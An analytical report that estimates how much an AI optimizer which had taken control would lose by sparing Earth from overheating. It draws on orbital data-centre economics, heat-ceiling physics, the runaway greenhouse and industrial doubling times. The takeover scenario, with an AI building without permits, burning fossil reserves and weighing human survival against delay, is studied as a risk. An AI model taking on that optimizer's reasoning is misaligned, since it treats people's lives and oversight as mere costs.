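Christiano and Greenblatt, like Yudkowsky and Soares, treat sparing Earth as something that would delay an optimizer. A third view is that industry and computing will move to space anyway because it is a better place to build. Sunlight there is stronger and almost constant, there is room for far more machines, and the machines can radiate heat away without warming an ocean. If this view is right, an optimizer would go to space even if nobody lived on Earth, so sparing the planet would cause almost no delay.

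In 1974 Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton, proposed large space settlements built mostly from lunar material, and argued that nearly all industry could leave Earth within about a century. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, has said that heavy industry should move to space and leave Earth for homes and light industry. Both were thinking of industry run by people who would like to keep it away from their homes. An AI might not share that wish, so the argument that it would move industry off Earth has to rest on cost and speed alone.

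Computing is the first large industry that companies have made such plans for, since its product is data, which can be beamed to the ground. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, which would put its AI chips on clusters of satellites. In January 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports that SpaceX presented them as a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization", one that can use its star's full power. Murphy's *Forecast 2050* reports a similar belief from Philip Johnston, who founded the start-up Starcloud to build data centres in orbit.

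### What a gigawatt of computing costs

Musk has said that space will be the cheapest place to run AI within two or three years. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (May 2026) studies in detail whether that is plausible. It assumes that no transformative AI arrives in the meantime, so it describes companies buying data centres in an ordinary market.

The study compares six ways to supply one gigawatt of computing for five years. Chips and servers cost $25.6 billion in every case. The last column below excludes that sum to show the cost of the location itself.

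| Scenario | Total, $ billion | Without chips and servers |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | 37.6 | 12.0 |
| Ground, off-grid with full battery storage | 42.5 | 16.9 |
| Ground, solar with gas backup | 36.8 | 11.2 |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | 48.2 | 22.6 |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | 35.0 | 9.4 |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | 30.3 | 4.7 |

Computing in orbit would cost about the same as computing on the ground if launch prices fell to around $100 per kilogram, a fifteenth of the present price of about $1,500. At $100 per kilogram, orbit is only about 5% cheaper than the best option on the ground, and at $50 it is about 18% cheaper. These two cases also assume that engineers make the servers 17% and 54% lighter. Even with these lighter servers, the savings are modest because the chips cost the same everywhere.

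### Sunlight and the price of launch

The main argument for orbit is that solar panels produce more energy there. A satellite that follows the boundary between day and night is in sunlight 90 to 95% of the time, and a square metre facing the Sun there receives an average of 1,220 to 1,290 watts. Forethought puts the average at a good site on the ground at 270 to 410 watts, after losses to night, weather and the atmosphere. The same panel therefore yields roughly three to five times as much energy in orbit. Google says it yields up to eight times as much, according to Xinhua's *Google launches satellite carrying AI chips to test performance in space* (2026). That larger ratio implies a comparison with a poor solar site, averaging about 160 watts.

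The cost of launch cancels much of this advantage. To deliver one kilowatt continuously for five years, a solar array like those on SpaceX's Starlink communication satellites would weigh about 17.6 kilograms and cost about $1,200 to make. Off-grid solar on the ground, with gas backup, costs about $5,600 per kilowatt. The array in orbit would match that if launching it cost $4,400, or $250 per kilogram. At today's price, launch alone would cost more than $26,000.

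SpaceX's Starship seems to be the only rocket likely to bring the price down far enough soon. Forethought estimates $475 per kilogram if SpaceX discards the whole rocket after each flight, $93 if both stages fly ten times, and $51 if both fly twenty-five times. SpaceX has flown one of its older Falcon boosters 33 times, though around 15 is typical. But Falcon's upper stage doesn't return, and reusing Starship's upper stage is the difficult part. By early 2026, Starship had flown 11 times, and SpaceX had not caught an upper stage or flown one twice.

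### Cooling, broken chips and slow links

Forethought concludes that cooling, the best-known objection to orbital data centres, is a modest expense. Radiators account for 2 to 5% of the total cost in its study. They are thin carbon-fibre panels that shed about 175 to 360 watts per kilogram, compared with about 13 for those on the International Space Station, but nobody has flown such radiators at the necessary scale.

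Forethought estimates the extra cost at over $8 billion per gigawatt, with launch at $250 per kilogram, if engineers could not improve on the space station's radiator design. That looks too low, because at 13 watts per kilogram, radiators for one gigawatt would weigh about 77,000 tonnes and cost about $19 billion to launch at that price. Orbital computing therefore needs much better radiators as well as cheaper rockets.

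A reader also found a mistake in the study's radiator equation, which understated how much heat the panels absorb from Earth. Correcting it reduces the heat each square metre sheds at 20 °C from 633 to 522 watts and adds about 1% to the total cost. The same reader cited an estimate of about $0.7 billion per gigawatt for cooling on the ground, compared with the roughly $3 billion Forethought had assumed. So cooling may not be cheaper in space than on the ground, contrary to what the study suggested, but it would still be affordable with good radiators.

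Broken chips are a larger expense. Technicians can replace failed chips on the ground but not in orbit, where the panels and radiators that served them go to waste. Forethought assumes a failure rate of about 9% a year, based on Meta's experience, which means losing 38% of the original computing power in five years. To make up for this, the model adds 38% to the cost of everything except the chips. The true rate in orbit could be higher or lower. Radiation may be less of a problem than it sounds, since one of Google's chips survived about twenty times the expected five-year dose without permanent faults.

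Slow links between satellites also limit what the chips could do. Training a leading AI model requires thousands of chips to exchange results at every step. Today's laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second, far less than training needs. Running a finished model to answer separate requests is much easier to divide among satellites, so Forethought expects early orbital computing to be used mostly for that.

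### How much computing might move

Forethought gives a slow and a fast scenario for the growth of orbital computing, which it treats as roughly the 10th and 90th percentiles. In the slow scenario, Starship reaches rapid reuse only in mid-2030, and about 1,095 launches during 2031 put 4 gigawatts of computing into orbit. By then, builders on the ground would have added perhaps 100 gigawatts. In the fast scenario, SpaceX reaches rapid reuse by 2027, launches more than 10,000 times in 2028, and has up to 100 gigawatts in orbit by the end of 2030.

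The study's overall judgement is closer to the slow scenario for this decade. Forethought thinks orbital data centres probably won't supply a meaningful share of AI computing, such as 10% of new capacity, before 2030. But it finds it credible that much or even most new capacity could go to space during the 2030s.

Moving computing off Earth would require regulators to allow many more launches. US approvals for Starship's launch sites allow 145 flights a year, enough to add only about half a gigawatt of computing annually. Forethought estimates that the limit would have to rise at least 35-fold.

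### What has flown by December 2026

Orbital computing hardware exists, but only in very small amounts. Google's first Suncatcher satellite, built with the Earth-imaging company Planet, launched on a SpaceX rocket on 1 October 2026 (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). It carries four of Google's AI chips. Google has made contact with it and reports that it is working as expected. The flight tests whether the chips can withstand launch, radiation and extreme temperatures (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*).

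Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram test satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 chip in 2025. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites, which have run Alibaba's Qwen3 model in orbit. For comparison, a one-gigawatt data centre would hold several hundred thousand chips if each needed one to two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment.

SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company xAI, has the largest plans. On 25 November 2026 the FCC conditionally approved its network of up to a million satellites, named Starmind, at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometres. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and all of them by 2040. SpaceX hopes to move much faster. According to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Orders 6,000 Racks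 for Orbital Data Center in 2027*, the company has ordered 6,000 racks of computers for 2027 and plans a one-gigawatt deployment.

The computers for Starmind are also at an early stage. On 1 December Nvidia presented a version of its Vera Rubin AI system redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) describes the system's use in Starmind satellites as still to come.

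| Company | Flown | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Google | One satellite with four AI chips | Clusters of linked satellites |
| Starcloud | One test satellite with one AI chip | 88,000 satellites; later, a station of 40-megawatt modules |
| SpaceX with xAI | Starship test flights and Starlink, but no Starmind network | Up to one million satellites |
| Blue Origin | The New Glenn rocket, whose booster first landed in November 2025 | 51,600 satellites |

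### The sceptics' case

Sceptics doubt both the prices and the dates. The Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026) is generally favourable to orbital computing, yet it puts the present cost before chips at about $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground. Forethought's figures imply a similarly high cost in orbit. In its slow scenario, each launch delivers about 3.7 megawatts of computing. With 150 tonnes of cargo, that is about 41 kilograms per kilowatt, which at $1,500 per kilogram costs about $62 per watt to launch, excluding the cost of the satellite. The case for orbit therefore depends on a fall in launch prices that hasn't happened yet.

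One listener to the Forethought podcast about the study gave less than a 5% chance that launch costs would fall to $100 per kilogram, or that Starship would fly daily, by 2032. Another reader thought 10,000 launches in 2028 was far too many, because SpaceX would have to launch about fifty times as often within two years, using a rocket still in development. The same reader believed the study allowed only about $4 per watt for each satellite's body, engines, control systems and assembly, around a hundredth of what competing suppliers charge today. The owner of a data centre on the ground can also replace chips early, or keep running them after five years if they are still useful, while the owner of a satellite at the end of its life can't do either.

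Amazon's satellite business, the operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society all objected to SpaceX's application to put a million satellites in low orbit, about fifty times the number of satellites now in orbit. Concerns raised in the proceedings included radio interference, debris, congestion and environmental damage. Forethought thinks traffic management could cope, but acknowledges the risk of a runaway chain of collisions that would make some orbits unusable.

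These are good reasons to doubt that space will be cheap by 2030, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it could become cheap for an AI that can redesign rockets, run factories without human workers and wait a few years. Forethought estimates that propellant and ground operations set a minimum launch cost of about $13 per kilogram, and nothing in the sceptics' case shows that a capable AI couldn't get close to that.

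### Cheaper later is not the same as first

Even if space becomes the cheapest place to run computers, moving data centres there would solve only a small part of the problem of keeping Earth livable. Forethought cites a projection that data centres will need 171 to 219 gigawatts in 2030, which is about 1% of present human energy use. If all of them moved to orbit, the other 99% would stay on Earth. So would the mines and factories needed to build the satellites, including the factories that make the chips, which account for most of the cost of an orbital data centre.

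An orbital industry that depends on Earth could damage the planet in new ways. Old satellites burn up on re-entry and leave aluminium oxide in the upper atmosphere. Forethought estimates that 100 gigawatts of orbital computing would deposit 30 to 70 times as much as the satellite networks companies now plan, which might affect ozone. Human energy use is now two hundred times 100 gigawatts. Moving growth on that scale to orbit with the same kind of satellites would require a different way to dispose of them, such as using higher orbits where dead satellites can stay.

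Part of space's advantage is that human institutions slow construction on Earth. Projects on the ground wait years for a grid connection and face local opposition. One industry tracker counted $98 billion of US projects that residents had blocked or delayed by mid-2025. Forethought thinks space may therefore soon be the fastest place to build, even if it isn't the cheapest. But an AI that had taken control wouldn't need to wait for permits. Musk's xAI built its data centre in Memphis in 122 days by supplying much of its own power, and an AI with robot builders and no local opposition could presumably work faster. Limits on launches would disappear too, but rockets would still have to lift every kilogram sent to space.

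That lifting takes energy as well as money. A Starship launch burns about 4,500 tonnes of propellant. If a little over a fifth of that is methane, at 50 megajoules per kilogram, the fuel releases about 5 × 10¹³ joules. The launch delivers 3.7 megawatts of computing, and its solar panels would take about five months to supply that much energy. In five months, solar industry on the ground could double between five and fifteen times at the pace Binder found for short-lived equipment. If the rocket carried only the lightest solar arrays in Forethought's study, they would generate as much energy as the fuel released in about a month, but they would have no computers to power.

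An optimizer trying to expand quickly could keep building data centres on Earth long after space had become cheaper. It would choose between sites by how soon each one helps it build the next data centre, whereas a company would compare costs over five years. Building from lunar material would avoid most of the launches, but somebody would first have to set up factories on the Moon.

An optimizer also doesn't have to choose between Earth and space. It would expand on Earth wherever another machine there added more to its growth than the same effort spent on going to space, and it would do both at once if both were worthwhile. The best sites on Earth would fill first, and going to space would become more attractive as they ran out, but the planet could overheat before that happened.

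### A burst of fossil fuel

Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* leaves transformative AI out of its forecast. Forethought's first guess is that such AI could speed up the move to space, but a footnote adds that the pressure to grow might be strong enough to encourage "aggressive usage of non-renewables on Earth like oil and gas". The move to space would then come later, after a large one-time expansion on the ground. Forethought calls this speculative and hasn't modelled it.

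If known reserves of coal, oil and gas hold about 4 × 10²² joules, they could meet present energy demand for nearly seventy years. In such a burst, an economy using a hundred times as much energy would burn through them in about eight months and release roughly 3.4 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide. At the usual estimate of 0.45 °C per trillion tonnes, that would warm Earth by about 1.5 °C, more than all the warming people have caused so far. This would be disastrous for many ecosystems and dangerous for many people, but it would not come close to boiling the oceans.

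Fossil fuel would be most useful at the beginning, when existing power stations can burn it at once and a new solar industry is still small. An optimizer that covered all land with Binder's solar power system would have about 300 times as much power as humanity uses now, and fossil reserves could supply that much for only about eleven weeks. Giving up this burst of fossil energy might therefore cause a short delay early on, but nobody has calculated how short.

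Competition would make the burst harder to resist. In a Forethought podcast, Binder discussed why choosing to grow slowly is unstable when rivals can grow faster. Even rivals who all preferred space in the long run might use up Earth first.

### When leaving early costs nothing

The third view is right at the largest scale. Forethought notes that computing in space could grow about a billion times beyond any limit on Earth. But the danger to people comes from the first dozen or so doublings, well before growth reaches that scale.

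Sparing Earth from overheating causes no delay if the optimizer, caring only about speed, would leave before its industry reached the heat ceiling. If it would leave later than that, it has to do some of its doublings somewhere slower. Suppose its fastest plan is to double its industry eight times on Earth before moving, but the heat ceiling allows only five. If each doubling takes two weeks on Earth and four in space, doing the last three in space delays it by six weeks.

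## How much industry Earth can carry, and what stopping there costs

A heat ceiling of about 10¹⁵ watts would probably keep Earth livable, though warmer than it is now. That is about fifty times the power people use today, so an economy that kept doubling its energy use would reach it after five to six doublings. The delay from stopping there depends on how many more doublings Earth could hold if nobody tried to save its oceans and forests, and on how much longer each of those doublings would take in space.

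In 1969 the Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko, whom Balbi and Lingam quote, warned that if energy use kept growing at the same rate, within two hundred years it would release heat comparable with the heat Earth receives from the Sun. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman applies the point to an automated economy. He says nuclear power stations could supply a very large amount of energy, but the heat they release would limit them.

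### Setting the heat ceiling

Balbi and Lingam treat Earth as one surface with one temperature. Their formula for the warming caused by added heat is

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1]

where T₀ is the present average temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C), F is the sunlight that Earth absorbs, about 238 watts per square metre, and Q is the added heat per square metre. Suppose that industry released heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth intercepts. That would be 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 3.3 watts per square metre, and the formula gives a warming of about 1 °C.

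The real warming would be larger, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps nearly 4 watts per square metre and, by the usual best estimate, would eventually warm Earth by about 3 °C. If a watt of waste heat warms the planet as much as a watt of trapped heat, 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts would eventually warm it by about 2.5 °C.

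The table applies both methods to larger amounts of heat. The column with feedbacks scales up the carbon dioxide estimate, which becomes less reliable as the warming grows.

| Heat released, watts | Watts per square metre | Warming by the formula | Warming with feedbacks | Doublings from present energy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.0 | 0.6 °C | 1.5 °C | 5.6 |
| 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 3.3 | 1.0 °C | 2.5 °C | 6.4 |
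| 4 × 10¹⁵ | 8 | 2.3 °C | 6 °C | 7.6 |
| 8 × 10¹⁵ | 16 | 4.6 °C | 12 °C | 8.6 |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6 °C might collapse biodiversity worldwide, because species depend on one another. At 12 °C, large parts of the planet could become too hot for humans and other placental mammals. With climate feedbacks included, industry would cross the 6 °C threshold at about 4 × 10¹⁵ watts and the 12 °C threshold at about twice that.

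A ceiling of 10¹⁵ watts leaves a safety margin of two doublings below the first threshold, but running industry at that level would eventually add about 1.5 °C to the 1.37 °C of warming that humans had caused by 2025. This would badly damage coral reefs and other ecosystems. An optimizer could offset some of the warming by removing carbon dioxide from the air. If removal takes 10 gigajoules per tonne, a tenth of the power allowed under the ceiling would remove a trillion tonnes in a little over three years and cool Earth by roughly 0.45 °C.

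Balbi and Lingam also state a maximum power for an industrial species on an Earth-like planet, equivalent to between 3 × 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ watts. Its agreement with this section's ceiling is probably a coincidence, because their equation gives a value hundreds of times higher when applied to the usual edges of the Sun's habitable zone.

### The limit set by water vapour

An optimizer that didn't care about living things could go well past 10¹⁵ watts. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate that waste heat would bring Earth's surface to 100 °C after about 14 doublings of present energy use, at roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ watts. If energy use grew by 15% a year, the recent growth rate of data-centre demand, it would reach that level in 67 years. Nachtrieb works at MIT's business school and Smith at Blue Origin, which has a commercial interest in moving industry to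 space.

Their model lets the hot surface radiate as if nothing above it trapped the heat. *The Runaway Greenhouse* (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012) explains why a planet with an ocean can't do that. Heat escapes to space mainly from the height where the water vapour above is thin enough to let it through. In a very moist atmosphere, the physics of condensing water fixes the temperature at that height. Further surface warming evaporates more water, which adds steam below that height, but the layer radiating to space stays as cool as before. The planet can then shed no more than about 290 to 310 watts per square metre, however hot the ground becomes.

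Earth now radiates about 239 watts per square metre to space. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) gives a slightly wider range for the limit, 280 to 310, and tests whether a planet exceeds it by adding the planet's internal heat to the starlight it absorbs. Industrial heat can be added in the same way, which leaves Earth room for another 41 to 71 watts per square metre, or about 2 to 4 × 10¹⁶ watts over the whole planet. Beyond that, Earth would keep warming until the entire ocean had evaporated and the surface had reached around 1,400 kelvin.

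The exact limit is uncertain. *How does the background atmosphere affect the onset of the runaway greenhouse?* (2021) examines how nitrogen, the main gas in Earth's air, lets a moist atmosphere radiate more than the limit for pure steam. Changes in clouds could raise or lower the amount of sunlight Earth absorbs, and Goldblatt and Watson say that hot, steamy atmospheres are poorly understood. Even so, a wet Earth would probably enter a runaway greenhouse about four doublings of power before the level that Nachtrieb and Smith calculate.

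### Solar power saves heat and takes land

Solar panels on the ground add less heat than reactors do, but how much less depends on what they cover. Balbi and Lingam's figure of 0.3 watts of new heat per watt of power assumes a perfect panel. Binder's design, a thin plastic film, turns an average of about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre into 40 watts of electricity. If the film reflects 10% of the light, the new heat depends on how much the surface beneath it used to reflect.

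| Surface covered | Light it reflects | New heat per watt of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Bright desert | 35% | 1.25 watts |
| Average land | 20% | 0.5 watts |
| Dark forest | 12% | 0.1 watts |
| Open sea | 6% | None; slight cooling |

Solar panels would therefore add some of the most heat in deserts, where there is the least life to lose. Desert panels could cover about 13% of Earth's land before they reached the heat ceiling, and would deliver 8 × 10¹⁴ watts. On average land, panels could cover a third of all land and deliver 2 × 10¹⁵ watts, but they would displace a great deal of forest and farmland. Covering all land would yield the 6 × 10¹⁵ watts in Binder's analysis, but would add about three times as much heat as the ceiling allows.

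Putting solar panels at sea would partly avoid this. Panels covering a tenth of the ocean would deliver about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ watts and add no heat, but they would shade the plankton beneath them and have to survive storms. Shulman points out that most sunlight reaching Earth falls on the oceans and Antarctica, and that people rich enough to leave the oceans empty could get their power from space instead.

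Shulman thinks Earth might sustain harvesting 5 or 10% of its sunlight, enough for about a million watts per person. The upper end of that range looks too hot, because even perfect panels harvesting 10% would add about 5 × 10¹⁵ watts of heat by Balbi and Lingam's formula, and with feedbacks Earth would eventually warm by more than 7 °C. The ceiling of 10¹⁵ watts provides about 125,000 watts for each of eight billion people, compared with 2,500 today.

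### How quickly industry would reach the ceiling

Binder has made the most careful estimates of how fast an automated economy could grow. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), he starts with US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He adds the equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out, then replaces human workers with computers and robots costing $30,000 each. He assumes that the economy reinvests everything it makes and calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together.

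With present methods, the economy would double every 0.75 to 1.2 years. This estimate allows for construction delays, poorer ores and the extra equipment needed to replace fossil fuels. Robots and computers barely affect the estimate, because they are a small part of the total. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, the economy would still double in about two years. It would grow more slowly if people consumed much of what it made.

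The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the doubling time falls to between four and eight months if factories choose the best existing methods for a world of cheap robot labour. They no longer need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. They can also build lighter machines that wear out sooner and revive older methods that used more labour and less equipment.

Energy could grow faster still if Binder is right about his solar power system. He calculates how much energy it takes to make every part, including cables and batteries, and divides this by the energy the system delivers each day. For power carried 1,000 kilometres, the system delivers as much energy as it took to make in about ten days. Adding the energy needed to build the factories, and the time that materials spend in them, gives a doubling time of 16 days. His full range, which allows for slow transport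 between factories, is ten days to a month.

| Growth case | Doubling time | Time from present energy use to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Present production methods, fully automated | 9 months to 1.2 years | 4 to 7 years |
| Best existing methods for cheap robot labour | 4 to 8 months | 2 to 4 years |
| Binder's solar system, energy alone | 10 days to 1 month | 2 to 6 months |

The last column assumes an economy already built for fast growth, which today's is not. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double once AI can do all human work, and another two to double again. The first doubling takes longer because machine tools and construction workers are also needed elsewhere, and there are few robots at first.

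His solar estimate also covers only energy. He thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but he is less sure about robots and chips. A commenter under the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought leading-edge chips could well be the main bottleneck, though perhaps only after the fourth doubling. Binder, who said he hadn't investigated the question in detail, answered that chips are a small share of all equipment and that an economy could make up for slow chip factories by building more of them in advance. Another commenter suggested that older types of chip would be much easier to multiply than those made with the most advanced lithography machines. Whether chips slow growth on Earth makes little difference to the heat ceiling, but it could matter a great deal for the delay, because a factory in space would need chips too.

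Waiting times limit growth more severely as it speeds up. Binder illustrates this with a simple economy in which new machines take a time L to start working. If working machines can make a times their own value in new machines each year, the growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL)

Suppose that machines can reproduce their own value in a month. They would double every three weeks if new machines started working immediately, and every 37 days if each took a month to start. With that one-month delay, making the machines ten times as productive would only shorten the doubling time to 12 days. Long journeys between mines, factories and customers could therefore slow a space industry even if its machines were highly productive.

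Some engineers think Binder is too cautious. One reader of the third part had analysed a self-copying machine shop and found that making everything in it five times smaller cut its doubling time to about five weeks. Small machines finish most jobs faster, though ovens and electric motors scale down less well.

Protecting the climate could also slow growth before waste heat matters. In Binder's model, with present methods and no construction delays, the economy doubles about every 0.9 years on fossil fuels and every 1.5 years on solar power with batteries. But the advantage of fossil fuels would last only about two doublings, because growing the economy fourfold would largely exhaust the oil. Forgoing them would therefore delay growth by a little over a year. The delay would be much shorter for an optimizer that could build Binder's short-lived panels, since a solar industry using them would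 soon outgrow any fossil industry.

### Nine forgone doublings

No published source calculates how much delay a heat ceiling would cause, so the estimate below is this report's own. It is illustrative, and its accuracy depends on its assumptions.

An optimizer that doesn't care about life could run Earth's whole surface at 400 kelvin (127 °C). A surface that hot radiates about 1,450 watts per square metre, or 7.4 × 10¹⁷ watts over the planet. Absorbed sunlight accounts for 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of this, which leaves about 6 × 10¹⁷ watts for industry, 600 times the ceiling. An optimizer that stopped at the ceiling would therefore give up about nine doublings of its economy on Earth (2⁹ = 512).

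It wouldn't have to give up the growth itself, because it could do those nine doublings in space. Suppose that it moves the same share of its industry off-world as the optimizer that ignores the ceiling, only sooner and from a smaller base. If n is the number of forgone doublings, then

delay = n × (doubling time in space − doubling time on Earth)

Earth's industry can also keep running at the ceiling and exporting machines, but this doesn't shorten the delay. Whatever share Earth exports, the unconstrained optimizer could export the same share from its larger base.

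| Extra time per doubling in space | Delay with nine forgone doublings | Delay with five |
|---|---|---|
| None | Near zero | Near zero |
| 1 day | 9 days | 5 days |
| 2 weeks | 4 months | 10 weeks |
| 1 year | 9 years | 5 years |

The last column is for an unconstrained optimizer that keeps Earth's ocean and air, perhaps because it uses them for cooling. The runaway greenhouse would limit it to about 3 × 10¹⁶ watts, which is thirty times the ceiling. Stopping at the ceiling therefore gives up only about five doublings of power use.

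If industry could double as quickly in space as on Earth, sparing Earth would cause almost no delay, even though the planet could hold hundreds of times more machinery. Guesses made in forum discussions can therefore be tested by comparing doubling times. Greenblatt thought the delay would likely be less than a year, which requires each of nine doublings to take at most about six weeks longer in space. Christiano guessed about a month, which requires a difference of only about three days per doubling.

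A difference of three days is plausible if industry on Earth doubles in a week, but much less plausible if it doubles in a year. If every doubling took twice as long in space, whatever the technology, an industry that doubles every two weeks on Earth would lose four months, and one that doubles every year would lose nine years.

### What would change the delay

Nine is probably too many. To run the surface at 400 kelvin, the unconstrained optimizer would have to remove the ocean and most of the air, or lift its radiators above them. It would also need three and a half times the power of all the sunlight Earth intercepts, which would have to come from fusion or be beamed from space. By Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate, the heavy hydrogen in seawater could supply that much power, 6 × 10¹⁷ watts, for about 800,000 years. But Binder expects large nuclear plants to take much longer to build than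 solar fields, and there is no working fusion industry to copy.

Growth on Earth would therefore slow as good sites ran out and machines had to work on ground hotter than boiling water. Once a doubling on Earth took as long as one in space, an optimizer would gain nothing by staying. If that happened after three more doublings, the ceiling would delay it by only three times the difference in doubling time between Earth and space.

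A slow start in space would lengthen the delay. Suppose industry doubles every two weeks on Earth and every four weeks in space, but the first off-world factory takes six months to get working. Starting from today's energy use, industry on Earth would reach the ceiling after about eleven weeks, then stop growing for fifteen more until the factory was working. An optimizer without a ceiling could keep growing on Earth during those fifteen weeks, so the total delay would rise from four months to nearly eight. The remedy is to begin the off-world factory well before industry on Earth reaches the ceiling.

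The equal-share assumption could also fail if a smaller economy were unable to launch the same fraction of its industry, for example because it had too few good launch sites. Heat is unlikely to limit launches. The fuel for one Starship launch releases about 5 × 10¹³ joules, so a tenth of the power allowed under the ceiling could supply two launches per second, carrying about 300 tonnes of cargo in total. Exhaust and noise from that many launches would do damage, but an optimizer could start a large space industry with far fewer flights.

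The exact height of the ceiling affects the delay much less than the speed of growth in space does. Halving the ceiling to 5 × 10¹⁴ watts would add a tenth doubling in space, which would lengthen the delay by two weeks if each doubling took two weeks longer there than on Earth. An optimizer that had already accepted a four-month delay would give up relatively little more to protect reefs and ice sheets as well.

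### A brief overshoot

The ceiling applies to heat that industry releases year after year. A short burst could exceed it because the ocean warms slowly. Warming the top 100 metres of the ocean by 1 °C takes about 1.5 × 10²³ joules. If all the extra heat went into that layer and stayed there, the layer would warm by 1 °C in the following times.

| Heat above the ceiling, watts | Time to warm the upper ocean by 1 °C |
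|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 5 years |
| 10¹⁶ | 6 months |
| 10¹⁷ | 17 days |
| 6 × 10¹⁷ | 3 days |

A growing industry releases most of its heat near the end of its growth, and the total is about 1.4 times its final power multiplied by its doubling time. An industry that doubled every two weeks could grow from the ceiling to ten times the ceiling while releasing about 1.7 × 10²² joules, enough to warm the upper ocean by little more than 0.1 °C. An optimizer could then ship the extra machines into space or switch them off. Temporarily exceeding the ceiling in this way would recover about three of the nine doublings and shorten a four-month delay to about three months.

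The air would heat up much faster than the ocean. About 5 × 10²¹ joules would warm the whole atmosphere by 1 °C, and an industry at ten times the ceiling would release that much in six days. To use the ocean's capacity, the industry would have to put nearly all its heat directly into seawater and spread it widely enough to avoid overheating the coasts. The upper ocean would then need most of a decade to lose the heat, so the optimizer couldn't repeat the burst every year.

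Slow growth leaves much less room for an overshoot. If industry doubled every year, growing to ten times the ceiling would release enough heat to warm the upper ocean by about 3 °C, though the actual warming would be smaller if some of that heat escaped to space or sank into deeper water during those years.

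## Radiators, ocean cooling and sunshades

The heat ceiling depends on how much sunlight Earth absorbs and how easily its heat escapes, and an optimizer could change both. Balbi and Lingam write the balance for each square metre of the planet as

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

where S is the strength of sunlight at Earth's distance, A is the share that Earth reflects, Q is industrial heat and T is the surface temperature in kelvin. The Stefan–Boltzmann constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power, and τ measures how easily infrared gets out through the air. It is about 0.6 today. For Q to rise while T stays the same, an optimizer has to dim the sunlight, make Earth more reflective, or raise τ by removing greenhouse gases. Otherwise it has to send the heat out by a route that avoids the air, or store it somewhere for a while.

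Refrigeration on the ground can't cool the planet. Buchanan points out in *How we might ultimately cool the Earth* that leaving the fridge door open only makes a kitchen warmer, and that a machine that cools the whole planet would have to release its heat outside the atmosphere.

### Radiators in space

By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a flat panel in space that radiates from both sides sheds

P = 2εσAT⁴

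where A is now the panel's area and ε, its emissivity, compares it with a perfect radiator. Good coatings have an emissivity of about 0.9. At 350 kelvin (77 °C), each square metre of panel sheds about 1,530 watts, so a gigawatt of heat needs 0.65 square kilometres. The table repeats the calculation at other temperatures, ignoring any heat that the panel absorbs.

| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per square metre of panel | Panel area for 1 gigawatt |
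|---|---|---|
| 250 K (−23 °C) | 400 watts | 2.5 km² |
| 300 K (27 °C) | 830 watts | 1.2 km² |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 1,530 watts | 0.65 km² |
| 400 K (127 °C) | 2,610 watts | 0.38 km² |
| 600 K (327 °C) | 13,200 watts | 0.08 km² |

A furnace or a power station could use the small, hot radiators in the last row, but computers can't. Forethought notes that modern chips slow themselves down at around 83 to 85 °C, and that liquid coolant usually runs 15 to 25 degrees cooler than the chip. That limits the coolant to perhaps 40 to 60 °C. At 40 °C, a gigawatt needs about one square kilometre of panel, more than 1.5 times the area needed at 77 °C. Running everything hotter would reduce the panel area, but according to *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), it also shortens the chips' lives, makes them leak more current and leaves less margin for timing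 errors.

A heat pump could keep the chips cool and the radiator hot. To raise heat from 320 to 400 kelvin, an ideal pump uses energy equal to a quarter of the heat it moves, and the radiator must shed that energy too. The radiator would still be only about half the size of one running at 320 kelvin without a pump. Real pumps need more power than an ideal one, and therefore more solar panels. Forethought's first impression was that heat pumps would not be worth the trouble.

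Radiator panels in orbit also absorb sunlight and infrared from Earth. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) accounts for this, for imperfect views of empty space and for the power used by the rest of the satellite. Its reference design needs 2.5 square kilometres of radiating surface per gigawatt of computing, roughly double the 1.3 square kilometres for the ideal panel at 350 kelvin, counting both sides. The radiators are still less than half the size of the solar panels in the same design.

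### What radiators weigh

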